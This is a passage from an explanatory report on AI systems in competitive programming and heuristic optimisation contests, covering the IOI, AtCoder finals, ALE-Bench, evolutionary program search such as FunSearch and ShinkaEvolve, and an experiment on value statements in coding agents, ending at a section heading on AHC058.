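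For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues changed the last round. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, along with 50 programs to generate test inputs and check that they were valid. The harness ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs, ranked the results with a scoring script the model had also written, and submitted the top ten.

The researchers also stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This and other changes made it 3.7 times faster but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points. They accepted worse programs on average so that the system could write more of them. If every round ran in full, the system wrote 1,800 programs for each of the six problems. At the average length from the 2025 tests, that is about 900 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

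Scores on individual subtasks seem important to the method. On the 2025 IOI problems, the average rose from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct, the average rose from 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped rising. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail feedback gives the model too little information. The two contests also have different problems, so the remaining ICPC problems may just have been too hard. Still, the IOI's partial credit makes it somewhat like a score-based contest, because a program can earn more points without being completely correct.

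The live run used the official submission platform during the contest, before the problems were public. It had the same time limits as the contestants, the same 50 submissions per problem with at most one a minute, and no internet access. Like the contestants, it could run code locally. But the run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were not equal.

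The system lost 64.6 points. Ficek and colleagues report only its total, so it is unclear on which problems or subtasks it lost them. They also report five later runs with the ordinary version of GenCorrect, which scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7. The lowest score is just under Xu's, so a single run could have lost to the best human. The highest was still more than 54 points short of full marks. Luck therefore explains some of the missing points, but there were probably also subtasks that the system could not solve with this much computing power.

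### The 2026 AtCoder Algorithm final

The AtCoder final in July was a better test of observation. Przemysław Dębiak, a leading contestant known as Psyho, told followers that the division's problems are known for requiring much thought and relatively little coding. This resembles Zheng and colleagues' description of observation-heavy problems, on which models had done worst a year earlier. OpenAI's 2025 models were not good enough to enter this division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

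In the final, 12 human contestants had seven hours to solve five problems, labelled A to E. OpenAI's system, which had won the heuristic final the day before, solved A, B and C quickly. After two hours it had failed several times at D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E later, earning all 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300, and nobody else solved C or E.

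Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the contest that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. He said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the problems in this final.

The system solved D only after hours of failed attempts, which is evidence that it could make use of extra time. Psyho commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or be completely helpless, but that this is no longer the case. METR had found much the same all-or-nothing behaviour in GPT-5.

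It is unclear whether the system used those hours to develop one line of thought or to make many separate attempts until one worked. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. A person who works on D for three hours can't use that time for the other problems, whereas the system may have worked on several at once.

Other conditions were closer to equal. The system had no internet access, and AtCoder judged solutions while the contest was running. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system won by so much that small advantages in the rules could hardly have changed the result.

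Since no human solved E, the best human, with 4,300 points, must have solved A and B, worth 900 points each, and D, worth 2,500. So at least one person solved D, which held up the machine for about three hours, while no human solved C, which held it up only briefly. The same kind of reversal occurred at the ICPC.

C was worth only 1,500 points, so a contestant with time for one more problem had a good reason to choose D. The results therefore don't show that C was harder than D for people. The machine did not have to choose if it could work on all five problems at once. Still, 12 of the best contestants in the world had seven hours, and none of those who tried C solved it.

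### Whether rare observations are still hard for machines

None of these contests has Zheng and colleagues' labels, so they do not directly test whether observation is still a weakness. A small experiment in November 2026 comes closer. NetEase's news report *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) gave three current models two problems from a Codeforces round for strong contestants, five days after the round.

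The harder problem, E2, is a game in which each player has a set of pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player either passes or uses one piece to attack an opposing piece, which removes the smaller of the two, or both if they are equal. Whoever runs out of pieces first loses, and the program must work out who wins if both play perfectly.

With many pieces, there are too many sequences of moves to check. The key is to compare the largest pieces first. If one player's largest piece is bigger than any of the opponent's, the opponent can't remove it, and it can remove the opponent's pieces one after another. If the largest pieces are the same size, the player with more of them can trade them off and still have one left. The program needs a more detailed analysis only when both size and number are equal.

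Of the 519 contestants, only the round's winner solved E2, after almost 110 minutes and one failed attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 and a half minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. Both models found the rule about the largest pieces.

The other problem, D, asks which two of a large family of rearranged strings have the longest common beginning. By the end of the round, 58 people had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just under 7 minutes, Claude Opus 5.5 took a little over 7, and Gemini 4 Neon took 9. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon spent less than twice as long on E2 as on D, although 58 times as many people solved D.

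That ratio exaggerates the difference for people. Only 11 contestants submitted anything for E2, since most contestants had other problems to finish in the two hours, while the models were given one problem at a time. The reporters probably also chose E2 because almost nobody had solved it. They checked the models' programs themselves instead of submitting them to Codeforces. On 10,000 small games, both models' answers for E2 matched those of a slow, reliable program. On six sets of larger games, the two models' answers matched each other, but the reporters had no independent answers to check them against.

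Claude Opus 5.5 gave no solution to E2. After about seven and a half minutes, it returned a command to write and run a brute-force program on the sample inputs, apparently to check a conjecture about the winning rule. The command could not run because the reporters had switched off Claude's tools. GPT-6.2 Astra could run commands and Gemini could also write files, so the three did not compete on equal terms. Claude's failure suggests that a model with an idea may still depend heavily on being able to test it.

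Together with the AtCoder final, this is fairly strong evidence against the simple form of the 2025 conclusion. The need for an unusual observation no longer stops the best systems, and it seems to predict their solving times less well than it predicts how many people succeed. One reason may be that what counts as unusual depends on what a solver has seen before. A game that looks new to a contestant may resemble several in a model's training data. A model with tools can also examine thousands of small cases in the time a person needs for a few.

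D and E in the AtCoder final were nevertheless hard for both, possibly because a solver must find several ideas before anything confirms that one of them is right. Suppose a problem needs two independent ideas, and each occurs in one attempt out of a hundred. If the solver can confirm the first before looking for the second, finding both takes about 200 attempts on average. If both must appear in the same program before the judge accepts it, the average is 10,000. AtCoder's final gives no partial credit, so its judge cannot confirm the first idea alone. The IOI's subtasks sometimes can, and so can a brute-force test like the one Claude tried to run.

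## ALE-Bench: four-hour and two-week optimisation problems compared

In a score-based contest, an agent can usually tell whether an idea helped as soon as it runs the program. Two ideas can each raise the score separately, even if an exact-solution judge would accept them only together. Agents should therefore do well in these contests. In June 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and AtCoder published ALE-Bench, a benchmark made from past AHC problems. The best agent did very well on problems from four-hour contests and much less well on problems from contests lasting one to two weeks. ALE-Bench reports a gap between AI and human experts in long-term improvement. But the agents had at most four hours for either kind of problem, so the results don't separate the effect of time from the effect of the problems AtCoder chooses for long contests.

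### Old contests with their original leaderboards

ALE-Bench has 40 problems, 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. Human contestants had 3.5 to 6 hours for the short problems and 199 to 367 hours (about 8 to 15 days) for the long ones.

An agent can read the problem, run programs on practice inputs, generate more inputs and view a picture of what its program did. At the end it submits one program, which the benchmark runs on the hidden inputs from the original contest. The benchmark then calculates where the program's total score would have ranked among the human participants and converts that rank into a performance value.

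ALE-Bench differs from a live contest in the information and computing power available. People in a live contest can see the leaderboard while they work, and they may infer from a sudden jump in someone else's score that a better approach exists. Agents do not get this information. However, the rules let agents use unlimited computing power while they write the program, although the program itself must run on the same kind of processor as everyone else's.

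Since the problems were public, a model could have seen solutions in training. Imajuku and colleagues checked whether models did better on contests held before their training data ended, and found no notable difference. An AHC organiser also read the 12 programs that reached 2000 or more in the main four-hour test and found none close enough to a human submission to suggest copying.

### From one attempt to four hours

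In the first test, each of 22 models wrote a single program, with up to four corrections if it failed to run properly. OpenAI's o3-high averaged 1044, while people averaged 1260. No other model averaged above 1000. o3-high reached 1600 on 5 per cent of the problems, compared with 23.8 per cent for people, and never reached 2000.

Four of the models then had four hours per problem to improve their programs. After each version, the model received the program's scores on 50 practice inputs and wrote a summary of what it had tried. The next request contained this summary, the best program so far and the latest one, but not the rest of the conversation. At the end, the harness submitted the program that had scored best on the practice inputs.

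All four models gained more than 400 points on average. The best, o4-mini-high, rose from 841 to 1520, with 1677 on the short problems and 1307 on the long ones. People average about the same on both, 1252 on the short and 1257 on the long, as expected of a rank-based measure. o4-mini-high therefore slightly exceeded the human average on the long problems in four hours, while people had at least eight days.

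Four hours alone was not enough for a high score. Imajuku and colleagues also ran OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same time limit. It often stopped early, and with o4-mini-high as its model it averaged only 918.

The table gives average performance by format. The last three rows cover only the ten problems on which the researchers tested their own agent.

| System | Time or attempts | Problems | Short | Long |
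|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | one attempt | 40 | 664 | 672 |
| o3-high | one attempt | 40 | 1116 | 946 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | four hours | 40 | 1389 | 1301 |
| o4-mini-high | four hours | 40 | 1677 | 1307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | four hours | 10 | 1160 | 1237 |
| o4-mini-high | four hours | 10 | 1449 | 1373 |
| ALE-Agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | four hours | 10 | 2285 | 1474 |

With one attempt, the average model did equally well in both formats. The difference appeared mostly in the stronger systems.

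### Why o4-mini-high's rating was too high

o4-mini-high's 40 results give it an AtCoder rating of 2104, which would put it in the top 11.8 per cent of contestants. Its average performance was only in the top 22.3 per cent. The rating formula gives most weight to a contestant's best results, and the model's results varied a great deal.

Suppose two people each enter forty contests. One has a performance of 1520 every time, while the other alternates between 2100 and 940, which also averages 1520. Under AtCoder's original formula, the steady contestant ends with a rating of about 1520 and the erratic one with about 2090. o4-mini-high's performance was similarly erratic, ranging from 791 on ahc009 to 2545 on ahc020.

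The model reached high scores about as often as people with similar ratings. It reached a performance of 2400 on 5.0 per cent of the problems, while people rated between 2050 and 2150 did so in 4.0 per cent of their contests. But it reached 1600 on only 32.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 56.2 per cent of contests for the same people. Its result was closer to the 33.9 per cent for people rated between 1600 and 1700.

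The models also failed on different problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2446 on ahc009, where o4-mini-high had its worst result, and −70 on ahc020, where o4-mini-high had its best. The −70 was due to timeouts. Gemini sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 of the two seconds allowed, and small variations in speed pushed a few runs over the limit. One such run is enough to reduce the whole score to zero. This happened in two short contests, and without them Gemini's average on short contests would have been about 1520 instead of 1389.

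Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, shows average performance by default in its chart of the results, as Imajuku and colleagues recommend.

### What ALE-Agent added

Imajuku and colleagues designed ALE-Agent for these contests and tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five short and five long problems, which an AHC organiser had chosen to be fairly difficult and varied. To see what each part of the agent contributed, they began with a basic version that improves one program step by step. It averaged 1121 on the short problems and 1213 on the long ones.

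The first addition was expert advice in the prompt, which the agent picks at random from four options. One is to identify what makes the program slow. Two are about simulated annealing, covering how the program represents an answer and which small changes it tries. The fourth is to use beam search. On the delivery problem ahc006, for example, advice about small changes might lead the model to write a program that exchanges whole orders as well as moving single stops. The model first describes an improvement and then has three turns to implement it, and the agent keeps the best version.

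With the advice and the extra turns, the average score on the short problems rose by 327 points to 1448, but the average on the long problems fell by 134 to 1079. The fall may well be due to chance, since there were only five long problems, each run once, and one of them, ahc027, accounted for two thirds of the fall.

The second addition was a broad search over candidate programs. The agent stores every program it writes in a tree. It selects the most promising one, based on its score and how many of the 50 practice inputs it handles without error. It then asks the model for 30 different improvements at once, tests them all, adds them to the tree and selects again, never choosing the same program twice. If the leading program cannot be improved further, the search moves to another.

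This raised the average on the short problems by 837 points to 2285 and the average on the long problems by 395 points to 1474. It also raised the cost from about $11 to $100 per problem, because the agent now wrote around a thousand programs instead of fewer than a hundred. Most of ALE-Agent's improvement therefore came from the search.

AtCoder also let ALE-Agent enter two live contests, whose problems could not have been in its training data. In AHC046, an early version used only the broad search and finished 154th, with a performance of 1915. In AHC047, in May 2025, the agent finished 21st out of more than 1,000 participants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Its first solution would have placed 82nd. It improved by giving its annealing program a wider variety of changes to try and using an approximation to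 calculate scores faster. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent later won AHC058, another contest of about four hours.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Imajuku and colleagues attribute the models' good results on short problems mainly to the number of attempts. Sakana AI estimates that a person might revise a program a dozen times at most in four hours. A model can make about 100 revisions in that time, and ALE-Agent can make hundreds or thousands.

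If each attempt independently has a chance p of finding a winning idea, the chance that at least one of n attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an idea turns up in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance of finding it at least once is 2 per cent with 20 attempts, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts can therefore find the idea more often than a person who makes far fewer, even if each of its attempts is much less likely to succeed.

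The advantage of making many attempts is largest for moderately rare ideas. If an idea turns up in one attempt out of ten, a person with a dozen attempts has a 72 per cent chance of finding it. If it turns up once in a million attempts, even 1,000 attempts give only a 0.1 per cent chance. An expert's attempts may also be far better than the model's. An expert with a one in five chance on each attempt will find the idea within a dozen attempts 93 per cent of the time.

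Real attempts are not independent, because they come from one model given one problem statement, and most start from an earlier program. If the model chooses an unsuitable approach to a problem, it will probably do so again. If its chance of success per attempt is one in 500 on half of all problems and zero on the other half, the average is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 attempts succeed on 43 per cent of problems instead of 63 per cent. More attempts cannot raise that figure above 50 per cent.

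Attempts at a problem can strongly resemble each other. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus worked on AHC039, a short problem in which the program must draw a polygon. The agents' instructions differed in a statement of values. All ten agents given a statement favouring openness ended up searching over free cells or graph cuts, whereas all ten given one favouring conservation kept to a search by columns. Every agent in the first group outscored every agent in the second. More runs with the conservation statement would probably have produced more column searches.

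An agent can also do better by building on its earlier programs, because it does not have to find everything at once. The benchmark results seem to support this. According to a summary of the conference version of Imajuku and colleagues' paper, the best of 150 independently written programs did worse than a program refined step by step. Their conference poster also describes the benchmark as a test of long-horizon reasoning rather than brute-force exploration. ALE-Agent's success therefore probably depended on both making many attempts and having a score it could use to choose which ones to build on.

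ALE-Agent compares its programs on the same 50 inputs, so some score well by luck. If 1,000 programs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. This matters less for a person who compares a dozen versions, and someone with ten days can test the promising ones on thousands of new inputs.

### Whether length explains the weaker results on long problems

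The number of attempts cannot by itself explain why agents did worse on the long problems. Imajuku and colleagues point out that a person could not realistically write 1,000 programs even in a long contest, so ALE-Agent had more attempts than its human rivals in both formats. It still averaged only 1474 on the long problems.

Imajuku and colleagues stopped every run after four hours, although the benchmark's rules allow an agent to use the full length of the original contest. In the long contests, people were allowed 50 to 90 times as long as the agents, but someone who spends two hours every evening on a ten-day contest works for only 20 hours, five times the agents' limit.

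The short and long contests also had different kinds of problems. All six problems on which o4-mini-high reached 2000 came from short contests and suited simulated annealing. On one of them, the delivery problem ahc006, o4-mini-high scored 2472, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2456 and DeepSeek-R1 2440. A program can score well on such a problem by starting with a reasonable tour and trying standard changes very quickly, and models have learned those changes in training.

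The one notable exception came in ahc035, where contestants breed seeds over several generations to obtain one with the highest possible total across its qualities. Keeping only the seeds with the highest totals can permanently lose the best value of a particular quality, because a seed with an ordinary total might have it. DeepSeek-R1's program favoured seeds with many such best values and planted them so that neighbours complemented each other. It scored 2348 without annealing. Many of the people who ranked higher had started from a similar idea and then used annealing to improve the planting.

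On the long problems, different models often scored almost the same. All four scored between 1209 and 1216 on ahc025, and three of them scored between 959 and 971 on ahc033, a planning problem. They may have found the same obvious method and failed to improve on it. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent struggled when it had to design an algorithm by experimenting and watching how the program behaved. It also sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its code would take to run, or kept refining parts that hardly affected the score. More time might not have corrected these failings.

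The ten-problem subset gives some evidence that the choice of problems matters a lot. On all 40 problems, o4-mini-high did 370 points better in the short format. On the subset, which contains none of its six best problems, the difference was only 76 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the long problems. Yet people had as large a time advantage on the subset's long problems as on the full set's. Those six problems cannot fully explain o4-mini-high's better results in the short format, because its median result on the full set was also 350 points higher there.

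ALE-Agent used the same ten problems, the same model and the same four hours as Gemini's step-by-step refinement, but its average performance was 811 points higher in short contests than in long ones. This may be because performance depends on rank. In a four-hour contest, many people run out of time before they find an improvement, so an agent that finds it overtakes them. After ten days, most of the strong contestants have found it too, so the same improvement gains the agent fewer places. If so, part of the gap comes from people improving with more time, and an agent could show it without being worse at long tasks.

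Separating the two explanations would require giving agents ten days on the long problems or giving people only four hours. Imajuku and colleagues did neither, but they did plot score against time. On ahc041, a short problem, o4-mini-high's score was still improving significantly midway through its run. On ahc045, from a ten-day contest, its score hardly improved over the four hours. More time with the same method would probably have achieved little on ahc045, though this is one run on one problem.

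In *KAPSO* (2026), an agent called Leeroo, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1909 on the ten problems, compared with ALE-Agent's 1879, and cost slightly less to run. On the long problem ahc016, Leeroo scored 2022 and ALE-Agent 1457, so the same model could do much better on that problem with a different method, at a similar cost. On the other nine problems, Leeroo averaged about 30 points less than ALE-Agent, and *KAPSO* warns that results from so few contests are noisy.

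### Results from newer models

The official leaderboard, Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025, last updated in March 2026), now tests models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds of refinement instead of a fixed number of hours. For the single round, Sakana AI generates 15 programs and uses the one with the median score to reduce the effect of luck. This setup makes models easier to compare, but 16 rounds are far fewer than the hundred or so that o4-mini-high completed in four hours, and a model's score after 16 rounds is weak evidence of what it could do in ten days.

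A published set of results from Imajuku and colleagues' benchmark covers 102 models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but records only whether each program ran without errors and gave legal answers, not how good those answers were. GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time at its highest setting and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time, while the much older o4-mini-high managed 98 per cent. Writing a legal program was therefore no longer the difficulty by 2025.

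The experiment with value statements better shows recent progress on short problems. The agents that favoured openness beat the human winner's program on AHC039, a problem on which ALE-Agent would have finished fifth in 2025. They also beat the official leaderboard's entry for the same Claude model, so the harness made a difference here too. However, each run had 15 rounds of up to half an hour, or up to seven and a half hours in total, while people had four hours. Solutions to AHC039 had also been public since 2024, and the 2025 check for memorised solutions did not cover this model.

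## Programs improved by machine evolution: Hash Code and AHC039

In an early use of language models in score-based contests, people designed a program and a machine improved one part of it by evolutionary search. In this kind of search, a computer keeps a pool of programs, each with a score. It picks one or more good ones and sends their code to a language model, which writes a changed version. The computer runs that version on test inputs, adds it to the pool with its score, drops weak programs if the pool is full, and repeats.

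Keeping a pool of programs lets the search return to a weaker program whose descendants may surpass the current best, as ALE-Agent's tree of programs does. Keeping only the best program would be hill climbing and could get stuck in the same way. Many systems also divide the pool into "islands", groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so that the descendants of one early success do not fill the whole pool.

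### A human plan with machine-written details

Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on past rounds of Hash Code, a contest Google used to run (*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, 2024). Teams of two to four people had four hours for an NP-hard problem. Unlike AHC contestants, they received the actual inputs and submitted answers, not programs. A team could therefore run its program for much longer than two seconds and tailor it to a single input.

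For each problem, the researchers wrote a skeleton program, usually about 200 lines long, that read the input, built an answer one choice at a time and measured the result. At each choice, the skeleton called a short function to score every option, then took the option with the highest score. The researchers wrote only a crude first version of this function. FunSearch, an evolutionary search system using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then rewrote the function and left the skeleton unchanged.

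In the 2018 round, for example, teams scheduled rides for a fleet of self-driving cars. On one large input, the first version took the first ride in the list that a car could finish on time, and skipped any ride for which the car would arrive early. It earned 3.5 million points. Within two hours, FunSearch had a version that earned 11.7 million by letting cars wait and choosing the ride with the earliest possible pickup. A longer run added many bonuses and penalties, such as deductions for rides above certain lengths, and reached 12.3 million. Most of the improvement came from fixing an obvious weakness in the first version, but the last 5 per cent mattered too, because the longer run's function was generally good enough to beat the winning team over all the inputs.

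In all eight online qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022, the evolved programs reached the top 1 per cent of teams, and in five rounds they beat the first-placed team. The skeletons with their original functions never reached the top 1 per cent, and ranged from below the 20th percentile in 2018 to above the 90th in 2022.

Veličković and colleagues also tested whether a team could have done this during the contest. They limited FunSearch to two hours, in which it tested about 10,500 programs on average, and left the other two hours for writing the skeleton. The results would have qualified for the final in all but two years. However, the researchers sometimes revised a skeleton after studying FunSearch's output and did not time that work, so the test is weaker evidence that the human part would fit within the contest than that the machine part would.

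People did the more open-ended part of these tasks. They decided how to build an answer, which choices to score and what information the scoring function received. The machine did the most heuristic part, finding by trial and error which formulas and constants worked.

### AHC039 as a test on a new problem

Gemini might have seen Hash Code solutions in training. Veličković and colleagues therefore also tried a variant of AHC039, a contest that AtCoder held in November 2024, after the release of their model. The program receives the positions of mackerel and sardines on a map and must draw one closed net with only horizontal and vertical edges. According to *EvoDuet* (2026), which describes a later evolutionary system, the net may have at most 1,000 corners and a perimeter of at most 400,000 units. The score for each input is the number of mackerel inside the net minus the number of sardines,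 plus one, with a minimum of zero. The official score is the total over 150 hidden inputs, and the program has two seconds for each.

The researchers' skeleton divided the map into large squares and enlarged the net square by square. At first, the function scored a square by its mackerel minus its sardines. Evolution added two ideas that nothing in the first version suggested. The score now also depended on the fish in the surrounding squares, and it was higher for squares that touched several already in the net, which keeps the perimeter short.

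The function scored 541,173 on the 150 inputs that FunSearch had used to compare versions. Based on 1,500 fresh inputs, its expected contest total was about 528,000, give or take 10,000. This is lower because the function was partly fitted to the original inputs. A total of 528,000 would have placed between 9th and 17th, but this is an estimate from the researchers' own inputs. They wrote the skeleton in Python and do not report testing it under the two-second limit.

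### Evolving the whole program

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, let several language models edit, rewrite or combine whole programs. One of the ways their system can choose which program to change next is to give each one a weight

w = σ(λ(F − M)) / (1 + N),

where F is the program's score, M is the median score, N is the number of new versions already made from the program, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers high scores. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A median program that the search has never used has a weight of 0.5. A much better one, with σ = 0.9, has a weight of only 0.18 after four attempts to improve it, so the search is almost three times as likely to pick the neglected program. The system also screens out new programs that are nearly identical to old ones.

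On AHC039, ShinkaEvolve started from ALE-Agent's program, which adjusted the net by simulated annealing and would have finished fifth. ShinkaEvolve made the program faster by storing fish counts for regions of the map, and added a step that finds a fish on the wrong side of the net and moves the nearest edge to correct it. These changes raised the score by only 1.3 per cent, from 550,647 to 558,026, but that would have been enough for second place because the top scores were close together. Over ten AHC problems, ShinkaEvolve improved ALE-Agent's programs by about 2.3 per cent on average, and Lange and colleagues observed that its changes stayed close to the original algorithms.

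A program that people or another agent have already refined can thus limit a search as well as help it. *EvoX* (2026) compares several evolutionary systems that all started from ALE-Agent's programs. Their averages on the ten problems ranged from 1903 to 1958, against 1875 for ALE-Agent itself. The search loop in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) partly avoids this limit by starting from scratch after each failed attempt to improve the best program.

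In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) changed the model as well as the programs. Their system, TTT-Discover, also started from ALE-Agent's program. It wrote 512 programs at a time and, after each batch, used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write programs like the best ones. After 50 batches, at a cost of about $500, it had a program that built the net from overlapping rectangles. This program scored 567,062 points on AtCoder's judge, compared with 566,997 for the human winner. The margin of 65 points is less than half a fish per input, too little to show which program is better. The extra training helped, since the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without it scored 554,171.

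It is less clear how much the evolutionary method itself helps. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on the same ten problems, with a limit of 50 programs each. One method asked a model for 50 independent programs and kept the best. The other wrote ten at a time and showed the model a random selection of working programs from the previous batch. Each simpler method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. This may be because ShinkaEvolve uses some of its limited budget on small edits. The ranking might be different with thousands of programs.

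Gideoni and colleagues found that how people formulated a problem mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. This supports the view that the human part of the Hash Code work was the more valuable one. In AHC039, however, a model that writes the whole program can change the formulation too, for instance by using rectangles instead of edges.

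### Agents with different values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, the November 2026 experiment on AHC039, shows how much that choice can matter. Each run had one program and one agent, Claude Opus 5, instead of a pool. In each of 15 rounds, a fresh session of the agent started with only the code and notes saved from earlier rounds, made one change, tested it and saved the result.

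The groups differed in a statement of about 135 words in the agent's instructions. Agents in the openness group were told to prefer a bold transformation to a safe small change, and those in the conservation group were told to take the smallest well-tested step. Two other groups had statements about achievement and about benefiting others. Of the two control groups, one had a passage of similar length about pleasures such as birdsong and evening light, and the other had only a statement that the agent had no inherent values. Each group had ten runs, and a separate program scored the results on the 150 official inputs, which the agents could not see.

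The openness group averaged 571,927 points, above the human winner's score, and the conservation group averaged 511,544. The two control groups averaged almost the same, 549,616 and 550,220, so text length was not responsible. If the statements had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the openness group and the group without values would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000. However, the experiment made many comparisons across six tasks, and AHC039 showed the clearest separation. On the game 2048, the openness group did slightly worse than the group without values.

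The openness agents won despite running the supplied scoring program less often, about 33 times per run compared with 50 for the conservation agents, although they may also have used tests of their own. FunSearch had needed thousands of programs to tune one function. The openness agents' final programs averaged 1,771 lines, compared with 395 for the conservation agents, and used search methods that allowed a wider range of shapes.

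This suggests that a machine benefits from a task's openness when it explores different approaches. The result of a variation on the 2048 task is consistent with this. When the researchers fixed the search engine and let agents adjust only its settings, the differences between the groups shrank by more than half.

The win also did not hold up when the openness statement changed. The researchers rewrote it as rules, as outcomes and as character traits, and all three versions averaged less than the human winner's score. Agents that started with the original statement but could revise it also averaged less. However, the best run without any values scored 574,737, so the statement was not necessary for beating the winner.

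The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same openness statement, the cheaper Claude Sonnet averaged 478,869 and Claude Haiku averaged 292,861. GPT-6 Astra Max scored 589,508 on Sakana AI's leaderboard after 16 rounds of ordinary refinement, without a value statement. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Program | Starting point | AHC039 score |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 2024 | skeleton written by people | about 528,000 (estimate) |
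| ALE-Agent, 2025 | from scratch | 550,647 |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2025 | ALE-Agent's program | 558,026 |
| Human winner, 2024 | from scratch | 566,997 |
| TTT-Discover, 2026 | ALE-Agent's program | 567,062 |
| Claude Opus 5 without values, average | supplied starting program | 550,220 |
| Claude Opus 5 with openness, average | supplied starting program | 571,927 |
| GPT-6 Astra Max, 2026 | 16 rounds of refinement | 589,508 |

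### Winning after the contest

None of these machines competed in November 2024. The human scores come from four hours' work on an unfamiliar problem, while researchers could choose when to stop a search and which program to build on. ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover started from a program good enough for fifth place, so their running time excludes much of the work behind their results. The difference in time matters less for the agents with values, because the average openness run took only 2.6 hours, including the final scoring.

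It is harder to rule out that the models saw public solutions in training. The winner, terry_u16, published an account of his or her program in 2024. ALE-Agent used Gemini 2.5, whose training data runs to January 2025, two months after the contest. Systems that started from ALE-Agent's program would have inherited any ideas it contained from public solutions. The researchers in the values experiment checked their starting files for leaked answers and recorded no web searches, but neither check can show what Claude remembered from training.

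Simple copying would not explain the agents' results. Agents given the conservation statement were told to reuse proven approaches, yet they averaged 55,000 points less than the human winner. If Claude could easily have reproduced the winning program, these agents should have been the most likely to do so. The openness agents beat the winning score. They may have remembered useful ideas, but they must also have found improvements or combined ideas well. FunSearch is the cleanest test of whether a system can do well without remembering contest solutions, because its model came out before the contest, but FunSearch relied on a human plan and would not have won.

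AHC039 may be an unusually favourable problem. ALE-Agent's performance was 2880 on AHC039 but averaged about 2140 on the other four short problems that Imajuku and colleagues gave it. *KAPSO* notes that ALE-Agent did worse on similar short contests, and KAPSO's own agent reached only 2310 on AHC039. Gideoni and colleagues also suspect that the problem is an outlier, because their batch method did badly on it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose AHC039 because ShinkaEvolve had already reached second place there.

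## AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058: a four-hour contest won by an AI agent

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent finished first in AHC058, a live four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The problem was new, so the agent's models could not have been trained on solutions to it, and the agent had the same time limit as the human participants. Sakana AI says this was the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimisation contest.

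### Machines that make machines

In the problem, a company produces apples with ten lines of machines, each with four levels. Level 0 machines make apples, level 1 machines make level 0 machines of the same line, and so on up to level 3. The program starts with one apple and one machine of each of the 40 types, but every machine has a power of zero, so it makes nothing. On each of 500 turns, the program can spend apples to raise the power of one type by one. All machines then produce in proportion to their number and power. Lines differ in their output and prices, and each upgrade of a type costs more than the one before.

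According to the problem statement, reprinted by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a program that finishes an input with S apples earns 100,000 × log2(S) points, so doubling the apples adds 100,000 points. Contestants are ranked by their total score over 150 inputs. ALE-Agent's winning program finished a typical input with about 10^17 apples.

A much smaller version shows why an early choice of line is hard to undo. Suppose there are two lines, red and blue, with two levels each. A level 0 machine makes two apples per turn for each unit of power if it is red, and three if it is blue. The program buys four upgrades before the first turn, all at the same price, and the machines then run for ten turns. If a line has power p at level 0 and q at level 1, it makes

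A × p × (10 + 45q)

apples, where A is 2 for red and 3 for blue. The 45 comes from adding up the extra machines that level 1 has built by each turn.

Putting all four upgrades in the red line, two at each level, makes 400 apples, and doing the same in the blue line makes 600. A program that starts with the red plan and moves one upgrade to blue gets at most 250. The best total is 275 with two upgrades in blue and 350 with three. The two levels multiply each other's effect, so dividing the upgrades between lines weakens both.

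Hill climbing would therefore never leave the red plan. Simulated annealing could, but at a temperature of 50 it would accept the first change, which loses 150 apples, only about 5 per cent of the time. It would then need three more changes in the right direction, and from 250 apples it could easily return to 400.

The most productive lines also took many apples to upgrade. Changing one early purchase could leave the program without enough apples for later ones.

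### The expected solution

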